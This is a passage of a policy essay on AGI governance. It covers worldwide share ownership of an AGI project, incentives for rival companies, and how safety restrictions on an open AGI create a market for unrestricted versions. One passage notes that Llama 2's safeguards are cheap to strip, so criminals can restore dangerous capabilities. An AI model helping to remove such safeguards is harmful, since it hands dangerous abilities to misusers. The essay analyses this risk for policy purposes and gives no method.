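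Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than an AGI project owned by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Nationalisation scores about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The improvement is small, and people who can't afford shares would depend on governments, charities or pension funds to hold some for them.

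Much of this already exists. Anyone with access to the American stock market can buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. The binding promises to foreign investors are still missing.

Shared ownership can discourage a company from competing with the leader, but only if the company owns a large share of it. Suppose a company would make a $5 billion profit by entering the market, and its entry would cost the leader $20 billion. If the company owned a quarter of the leader, it would lose as much on its shares as it gained. If it owned a tenth, it would lose $2 billion and still be $3 billion better off. Competition authorities normally dislike such holdings because they discourage competition, so governments would have to tolerate them.

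Countries are harder to discourage from competing. Bostrom accepts that shares are not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, though they might make those projects less urgent. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, a satellite consortium whose member countries held shares and received a return on their investment. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still built a competing system, and several other countries launched their own satellites.

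This plan is also hard to combine with a free AGI. Shares are valuable because the company can charge for its product, so investors would get little if it gave its only product away. In one version of the plan, the government would license a single AGI company and ban the rest. That would stop the $3 billion rival, but it would also outlaw the open project.

### What a safe release leaves for a rival to sell

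| Arrangement | What customers get | What might keep the company out |
|---|---|---|
| Steering an open AGI | A free AGI, perhaps a slower-improving one | Low expected sales |
| Publishing safety methods and goals | No substitute | Nothing |
| Opening in stages | Access at cost at first, then a free AGI | Low expected sales, once access begins |
| International laboratory | A free AGI, if the laboratory publishes one | Low expected sales, or a treaty |
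| Promise to step aside | No substitute, unless the other project is open | The company's own consent |
| Open global investment | The chance to buy shares | Losses on its shares in the leader, or a licensing law |

Only the arrangements that provide customers with an AGI, free or at cost, work as the incentive argument describes. These are also the ones in which safety measures can create a market for the company.

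Suppose the open project removes most knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking from its AGI before publishing it. Most users won't notice, but two million scientists and security engineers would pay $500 a month for a complete system. In four months they would bring the company $4 billion, enough to justify building the $3 billion rival. The company would probably have longer than that, because the free system wouldn't catch up in these areas while the restriction lasted. In a year it would earn $12 billion.

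The better a restriction on an open model works, the more a company gains by selling a model without it. If the restriction is as cheap to remove as Llama 2's safeguards, users can restore what the project removed and have little reason to pay the company, but criminals can restore it too.

This conflict arises when a safeguard limits an ability that is both dangerous and valuable, such as finding security holes, designing viruses for medical research, or working for days without supervision. An AGI without these abilities would be much safer to publish, but it would lack some of what businesses would pay the most for. By contrast, a project that refuses to give instructions for making nerve gas would lose hardly any lawful business to rivals, because almost no honest customer needs them.

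The project could publish a restricted AGI and offer the full one at cost, on its own computers, to hospitals, laboratories and security firms it had vetted. The two million professionals would then have little reason to pay the company $500. But the project would keep its most capable system closed and decide who could use it, which is the kind of power many supporters of open AI want to prevent.

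Governments could also require every developer to apply the same restrictions. A company could then no longer make money by leaving them out, and the free AGI would be as good as anything its customers could legally buy elsewhere. The incentive argument would still hold for companies that obey the law. The rules wouldn't discourage a military programme or a developer in a country that hadn't adopted them, and either could start from the published weights.
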